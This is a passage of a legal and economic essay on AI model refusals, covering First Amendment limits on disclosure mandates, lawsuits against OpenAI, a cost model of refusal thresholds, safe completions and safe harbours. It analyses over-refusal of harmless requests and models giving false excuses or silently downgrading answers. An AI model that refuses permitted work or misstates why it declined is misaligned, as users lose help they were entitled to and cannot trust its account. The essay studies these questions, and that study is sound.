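In the fourth row, the false excuse appears in a reply, not an advertisement, so a company could argue that it is non-commercial speech. The FTC could answer that the seller is telling a paying customer what its product can do, which is closer to a label than to an essay. In *Bolger* (1983), the Supreme Court found that informational pamphlets about contraceptives were commercial speech because they were advertisements, mentioned a product and had an economic motive. A refusal message mentions a product and may have an economic motive, but it is not an advertisement.

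If the excuse is not commercial speech, the FTC might have to prove fraud in the strict sense. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that fraud requires more than a false statement, and that courts demand exacting proof to leave room for honest mistakes. The FTC would then have to show that someone at the company knew the excuse was false and intended users to believe it, which its ordinary deception test does not require.

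Szóka and colleagues also argue that the FTC is wrong to call a company's motive irrelevant, because speech without an economic motive isn't commercial. They seem to confuse two motives. A company may restrict its model for political reasons and still advertise it to make money, and the FTC would challenge the advertisement, not the restriction. The Court in *Bolger* also declined to say that all three features had to be present for speech to be commercial.

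Szóka and colleagues have a stronger argument about promises the government itself demands. A federal purchasing rule proposed in June 2026 would require suppliers' language models to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The FTC could not treat such a promise as evidence of what consumers want, they argue, because companies would make it to qualify for contracts. Otherwise one agency could require a vague promise of neutrality and another could punish the company for breaking it.

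### When the government may require a notice

Requiring a company to publish something is also compelled speech, but courts apply looser rules to commercial facts. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review. Courts start with strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say. They apply the *Central Hudson* test to commercial speech. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), and most disclosure laws survive it.

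Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which many people would not distinguish from fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. An advertiser has little interest in withholding a fact, so a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

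In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Court limited this leniency. California required licensed pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, using 29 words in as many as 13 languages, which the Court found too burdensome.

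A notice about refusals can fall on either side of that line, depending on who has to characterise what.

| Required notice | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "A different model answered this question" | Factual, so *Zauderer* probably applies |
| "This service declines requests about viruses" | Factual, if that is the company's policy |
| "This service declines requests about abortion" | Factual, but the subject invites an objection under *NIFLA* |
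| "This system is not designed to give the best answer" | An opinion about quality, so hard to defend |
| "This system puts ideology ahead of accuracy" | The government's view of the company's motives, so probably unconstitutional |

The first two notices tell users what the product did or will do, and a company can print them while still maintaining that its restrictions are sensible. The last notice requires the company to accept an accusation against itself. Anthropic would say that a biology filter makes its product better, and an engineer who adjusts a model to avoid ethnic stereotypes may believe the adjustment makes it more accurate, so neither could honestly sign the last notice. In a 2015 case about minerals from war zones, a federal appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself", and Public Knowledge and its co-signers think the same objection applies here.

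The third notice is harder to classify. Read broadly, *NIFLA* would put any statement that mentions abortion outside *Zauderer*. Under a narrower reading, what matters is whether the company has to take a side, and it doesn't take one by reporting its own policy. The Ninth Circuit applied something like the narrower reading in 2019, when it upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones because the warning didn't force retailers into a political dispute. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A notice about viruses is less open to that objection, since nobody disputes that the company's filter exists.

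The FTC's proposal is vulnerable mainly because it asks companies to disclose their objectives but doesn't settle the wording. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that companies will react by saying less than the law allows. They compare the proposal to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable. The commission could not ban anything, but the Supreme Court found that its threats worked as censorship. The comparison is somewhat strained, since the FTC has not named a particular company or answer. It would be much closer if the agency wrote to individual companies about their chatbots' politics.

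The FTC could most easily justify requiring a notice after proving deception. Some judges think *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. Even on that reading, an agency that proved a company was displaying the wrong model's name could require the company to display the right one.

### AI transparency laws in court

A pending case about training data may soon show how courts will treat a law that requires disclosures from every AI company, even those that haven't misled anyone. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, so the law remains in force while the case continues.

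Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech, although they don't advertise anything. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the law gives people information they need to choose among AI models. A notice about refusals is more relevant to that choice. Few subscribers compare training data before they pay, but a virologist would want to know that a service declines questions about viruses.

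xAI also argued that California really wanted to root out bias in training data. Bernal rejected this because the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony and not from the statute. A law on refusals would do better if it similarly avoided any mention of which restrictions the legislature disliked.

Although the judge was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the law was not correcting a misleading advertisement. He could not yet tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

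xAI has appealed. A supporting brief for the state's position, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech and that *Zauderer* should govern. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, told the appeals court that users need this kind of information to make decisions as consumers and citizens, as the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. The company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

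In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social-media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, racism and misinformation, using the state's categories. The judges thought the reports would force companies to take positions on heated political subjects, but suggested that a state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require an AI company to publish its existing refusal policy, but could not make it report how well it combats "ideological distortion".

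In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit made a similar distinction about a New York law on hateful conduct online. It reasoned that the law would compel speech if networks had to provide a special way to report hateful conduct as the state defined it. An AI law would raise the same difficulty if it defined "over-refusal" and made companies report how often they committed it. A company can count the requests its filter blocked, but to count the mistaken blocks it has to apply somebody's view of which requests were harmless.

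Public Knowledge and its co-signers suggest requiring companies to disclose their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. These prompts already exist, so companies would not have to write an admission of fault. In a 2026 study, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Disclosure would reveal an instruction to avoid elections or discuss only algebra, but not a refusal that the model learned in training or a filter that works outside the model.

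A useful notice would therefore also have to cover filters and model switches, but it would only need to name the blocked subject. Refusals that come from training are harder to list, because even the developer may not know every harmless question its model will decline. A law that required a complete list would force companies to guess, and a company that guessed wrong could face a deception claim over the notice.

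## How liability would change what companies train models to do

A company that loses a case over a refusal can train its model to answer more, or it can rewrite its notices and advertising and keep refusing. The choice depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the company. A simple model of that choice suggests that some legal rules would change how many requests companies refuse, while others would mostly change what they say about refusing.

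### When refusing is cheaper than answering

Suppose a company must decide how its model should treat one kind of request, such as questions about which household chemicals react dangerously. Most people who ask mean no harm, but a few do, and the model can't distinguish between them. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, and H the cost to the company of answering a harmful one. If the model answers, the company's expected cost is p × H.

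If the model refuses, there is a 1 − p chance that it has turned away a harmless user. That costs the company v in lost business and r in legal liability, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p)(v + r). The company refuses when answering costs more:

p × H > (1 − p)(v + r)

Solving for p gives the threshold. The company refuses when p is greater than (v + r) / (v + r + H).

For example, suppose H is $10, which could mean that one harmful answer in a million leads to a $10 million lawsuit and the rest cost the company nothing. Suppose also that v is one cent and that there is no liability for refusing. The threshold is then 0.01/10.01, or about 0.1%, so the company refuses any kind of request if more than about one in a thousand requests of that kind are harmful.

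Liability of 9 cents for each wrongful refusal would raise the threshold to 0.10/10.10, or about 1%. If 5 in 1,000 requests of some kind are harmful, answering one costs the company 5 cents on average. Refusing one costs about 1 cent without liability, so the company refuses all 1,000. Liability raises the cost of refusing to nearly 10 cents, so the company answers all 1,000, including the 995 harmless requests and the 5 harmful ones.

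Companies probably face far less than nine cents in liability per wrongful refusal today. A refused answer may be worth 20 cents to a subscriber, but hardly anyone sues over 20 cents, and r is the average over all wrongful refusals, including those nobody sues over. If one user in a hundred recovered 20 cents, r would be 0.2 cents and the threshold would rise only to 0.12%.

The model leaves out several things. A company has to estimate p from the text of a request, and p changes as attackers learn which wordings get through. The company may also refuse some requests because its staff think answering would be wrong, regardless of what refusing costs.

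Paying for better filters is an important way companies could respond to liability. If a service wrongly refused 5 million requests a month, liability of 9 cents each would cost it $450,000 a month. It could spend part of that amount on a filter that better distinguishes homework from weapons research. Anthropic's revision of its biology filter in August 2026 suggests that these improvements can be large. A better filter lets the company answer more harmless requests without answering more harmful ones, which raising the threshold for refusal can't do alone.

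The model also includes only the company's own costs. A biological attack could cost far more than any AI company could pay, and people might never trace it to a chatbot, so H is probably too low for the most dangerous subjects. But v is often too low too, because a user can lose much more from a refusal than the company does. Liability for wrongful refusals corrects only the error in v. For requests about viruses, it could make the company's decisions worse for society, even though it makes them fairer to the subscriber.

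### Punishing refusals or punishing concealment

The effect on the threshold depends heavily on which refusals the law penalises.

| Legal rule | v | r | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for refusals | $0.01 | 0 | $10 | 0.1% |
| Liability for every wrongful refusal | $0.01 | $0.09 | $10 | 1% |
| Liability only for concealment, and the company discloses | $0.01 | 0 | $10 | 0.1% |
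| No liability for refusals, and harmful answers cost ten times as much | $0.01 | 0 | $100 | 0.01% |
| Liability for every wrongful refusal, and harmful answers cost ten times as much | $0.01 | $0.09 | $100 | 0.1% |

If the law penalises only concealment, the company can avoid liability by announcing its refusals, and the threshold returns to its original level. The company would have a strong reason to announce them, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying California's maximum penalty of $2,500 for each hidden refusal would make r $2.50.

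Openness might still reduce refusals slightly, because subscribers can react to a refusal they notice. A silent downgrade loses the company little business if they don't notice it. If an open refusal cost the company 2 cents in lost business instead of 1, the threshold for refusing would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Companies might also respond to liability in ways that would leave users worse informed. Vague advertising carries the least legal risk, so a company might drop "unfiltered answers" and keep "thinking partner". It might also add a warning to every page that the service may decline some requests. A biologist couldn't learn from that warning whether the service would answer questions about viruses, and people soon stop reading a warning they see everywhere.

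Companies might also write down less, since their own records would often be the best evidence of concealment. A more cautious legal department might have cut the paragraph in which Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limits. Companies would still have to keep some records, because they need test results to defend themselves against claims that a model was unsafe. But they could publish fewer of those records and make their public rules for model behaviour shorter and less specific.

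A model that isn't sure of a fact can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. ZwillGen points out that developers have to choose how certain a model must be before it answers, and calls this an ordinary engineering trade-off. If the law made companies liable for every wrongful refusal but excused honest errors, as the FTC's proposal does for hallucinations, companies would save money by training their models to guess, and users would get more answers, including more wrong ones.

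### Removing the ability instead of refusing

A company can also avoid a refusal by making sure the model never learns the task. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run or modify it on their own computers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains that the developer can't easily monitor such copies or update their safeguards. A filter on Moonshot's own servers would therefore not affect those copies.

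Moonshot found that the model became better at attacking software as its later training expanded. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company then removed security-related data from both stages but kept general coding tasks.

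To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asked it to write a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. General coding skill evidently carries over to hacking, so removing the obvious material doesn't remove the ability.

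Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It was not responding to claims over refusals, but a law that penalised refusals would give other companies a further reason to keep their models from learning certain tasks. A model that has never learned a task can truthfully tell the user that it doesn't know how to do it, and that isn't a refusal. A customer could still complain if the company had advertised the missing skill.

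Removing knowledge before training could be worse for users than adding a filter. A company can narrow a filter in a few weeks, or switch it off for a hospital or a security firm, but it can't quickly restore the missing knowledge. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and its cuts presumably make its model less useful for that work too. A rule meant to produce more answers could therefore leave some professionals with a model that can't help them.

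### Lawsuits and laws that punish answering

So far, much stronger legal pressure has pushed companies toward refusing more. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

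One week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would reroute conversations showing acute distress to a more cautious model. OpenAI may have planned the change earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it. The rerouting then led paying customers to accuse the company of secretly switching models. A measure that reduces a company's risk of being sued for harming distressed users can therefore increase its risk of being sued for deceiving customers.

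In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The families were still in litigation with OpenAI there at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

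Other suits concern violence and medical advice:

- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).
- OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
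- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The epilepsy case shows how hard the decision can be. Many patients have good reasons to ask how doctors reduce a medicine, and a general explanation could help them talk to their own doctor. But if a jury awarded millions of dollars over a single fatal dose-reduction schedule, a company might block all questions on the subject.

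Eight state attorneys general added to the pressure on 14 October 2026 by filing separate but coordinated suits over OpenAI's safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states' examples of harm, which include encouragement of violence, dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice. The states also object that users can easily get around some safeguards. As of early December, none of the state suits, including Florida's and California's, appears to have reached a judgment on liability.

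Legislatures have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a humanlike relationship with the user. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, such as by referring the user to a crisis service. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. That minimum is 5,000 times the 20 cents that a refused answer might be worth. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

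If these suits and laws raised H, the cost of a harmful answer, from $10 to $100, the threshold for refusing would fall from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A company would then refuse a kind of request even if only one in 5,000 such requests was harmful. Liability of 9 cents for each wrongful refusal would only return the threshold to 0.1%.

The strictest state may also set the rule for everyone. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so differing state laws encourage "defensive over-compliance". The institute, which opposes separate state rules for AI, predicts this effect but doesn't measure it. It also accepts that states should enforce their general laws against fraud, the kind of law the attorneys general largely rely on.

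Not all of this pressure favours refusals. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also object to flattery and to models that imitate human emotion, which they see as ways to make users dependent. OpenAI could make ChatGPT less flattering without having it refuse any questions. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all may also fail someone who urgently needs to talk, so a company can't assume that more refusals will mean fewer deaths.

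### Safe completions

Companies had already begun to replace flat refusals before most of these suits. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The researchers asked o3, an older model, for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks, but worded the question in two ways. It answered the version that sounded technical and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

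The new method bases the reward on the model's answer. During training, one grader scores how safe a reply is and another how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. To illustrate, a bare refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a reply that declines the dangerous details, explains why and offers a useful alternative might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow.

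OpenAI also changed the rules themselves. Its models used to refuse requests that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends mainly on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with it and another to refuse, with no other differences between the two. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 did similarly well against o3, but those two models differed in many other ways, so that comparison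 is weaker evidence about the method.

On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe, and the new model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the replies that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and one of the larger gains partly reflects the scoring. Automated graders gave a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so a model that explained its refusals was bound to do better on malicious requests. The gains on clearly harmless requests were small. The method seems to help most when a request could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, which is where most arguments about over-refusal arise.

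*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives. It also proposes a way to improve the wording of a refusal without changing which requests the model declines.

Suppose that, in the threshold model, a partial answer removes 99% of the cost of helping a harmful user but gives a harmless user half of what they wanted. For the kind of request where 5 in 1,000 are harmful, and with no liability for refusals, the company's expected costs are about 5 cents for a full answer, 1 cent for a refusal and half a cent for a partial answer. The partial answer is cheapest, and it is also better for the harmless user than a refusal.

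The law could easily leave a company little reason to prefer a safer, partial answer to a full one. If the company owed half the liability for half an answer, the partial answer would cost it about 5 cents, the same as a full one. A rule against concealment would work better. In answering the fireworks question, GPT-5 plainly stated what it would not provide, so the user could look for it elsewhere. If it had given a general overview as if that were all it could offer, the same omission would have been a silent restriction.

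### Verified access

A company can also reduce mistaken refusals by finding out who is asking, as Anthropic does when it vets organisations for access to Mythos 5.2.

Suppose a company refuses a type of request when more than 0.1% of those requests are harmful. It receives 10,000 requests for help testing whether an attack works on a piece of software, and 200 of them (2%) are harmful, so it refuses them all. It then verifies a group of security professionals who made 4,000 of the requests, only 2 of which were harmful. The rate in that group is 0.05%, so the company can answer them. The rate among the remaining 6,000 requests rises to 3.3%, and the company continues to refuse those.

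This arrangement answers 3,998 harmless requests and 2 harmful ones, a much better ratio than answering everyone. It is less useful to students, hobbyists and independent researchers who can't easily prove that their work is legitimate. They may even face stricter filters than before, because requests from unverified users now look more suspicious. Attackers can also steal a verified account or get a job at a verified firm, so the company still has to monitor verified users.

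The law could encourage verification by counting it in a company's favour. In an unfairness case, the company could argue that a professional could have avoided the injury by completing a short application for full access. That argument would fail if approval took months or was open only to large organisations.

### How legal designs would affect dangerous requests

A legislature or agency that wanted fewer mistaken refusals could choose among several rules, which differ mainly in how many dangerous requests they would let through.

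| Rule | Harmless requests | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for every wrongful refusal | Fewer refusals, more guessing | Models answer more of them, unless filters improve |
| Liability only for concealment | About as many refusals, but users can see them | Little change |
| Safe harbour for refusals under a published policy | Fewer refusals on subjects outside the policy | Little change if the policy covers the dangerous subjects |
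| Liability for failing to adopt a reasonably priced better filter | Fewer refusals | Little change if courts judge filters well |
| Less liability for harmful answers | Fewer refusals | Models answer more of them |

In the threshold model, reducing liability for harmful answers has the same effect as penalising refusals, though it may seem gentler. If H falls from $10 to $1, the threshold rises to about 1%, just as it does when r rises to 9 cents. The company answers the same additional dangerous requests, but people harmed by those answers would find it harder to recover compensation.

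Sayyed's proposal to protect refusals that follow disclosed policies is similar to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

A safe harbour, combined with liability for other wrongful refusals, would let the threshold vary by subject. A company that listed virology in its policy would face no liability for refusing questions about viruses, so it could keep a threshold of 0.1% there. If it hadn't listed hay fever, it would be liable for wrongly refusing questions about that subject, and the threshold there would rise to 1%. Companies would be freest to refuse on subjects where a mistake could be catastrophic, as long as those were the subjects they listed.

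A company could abuse the safe harbour by reserving the right to decline any request, which would protect every refusal without telling users what to expect. The safe harbour should therefore cover only subjects that the company names in its policy specifically enough for a buyer to understand. A company could still list all of biology, but it would have to do so where customers could see it, and a competitor with a shorter list could advertise the difference.

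The protection should also depend on the company telling the user when the model declines. Otherwise, a company could publish a general policy and quietly weaken individual answers.

Liability for failing to adopt a better filter would target over-refusal more directly. Like the unfairness test, it could excuse a company for launching with a broad filter, but not for failing to improve it when it could do so at little cost. This would reward companies for telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, without forcing them to accept more danger. But a judge would have to decide how well a filter works against attacks that nobody has seen yet, and a company could argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to block.

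Such a rule could also discourage companies from improving their filters, if customers could use each narrower filter as proof that the old one was too broad. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. A plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes this. A statute on refusals could apply the same principle to a company that narrows its filter.

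A safe harbour could also protect published test results. Maier suggests that other developers could report comparisons like Moonshot's, which showed how well the model performed with and without the company's cuts. If the safe harbour required these reports and barred customers from using them as evidence of deception, companies would have less reason to keep the effects of their restrictions secret. The protection would have to exclude false reports and should still let customers prove the same restriction with other evidence.
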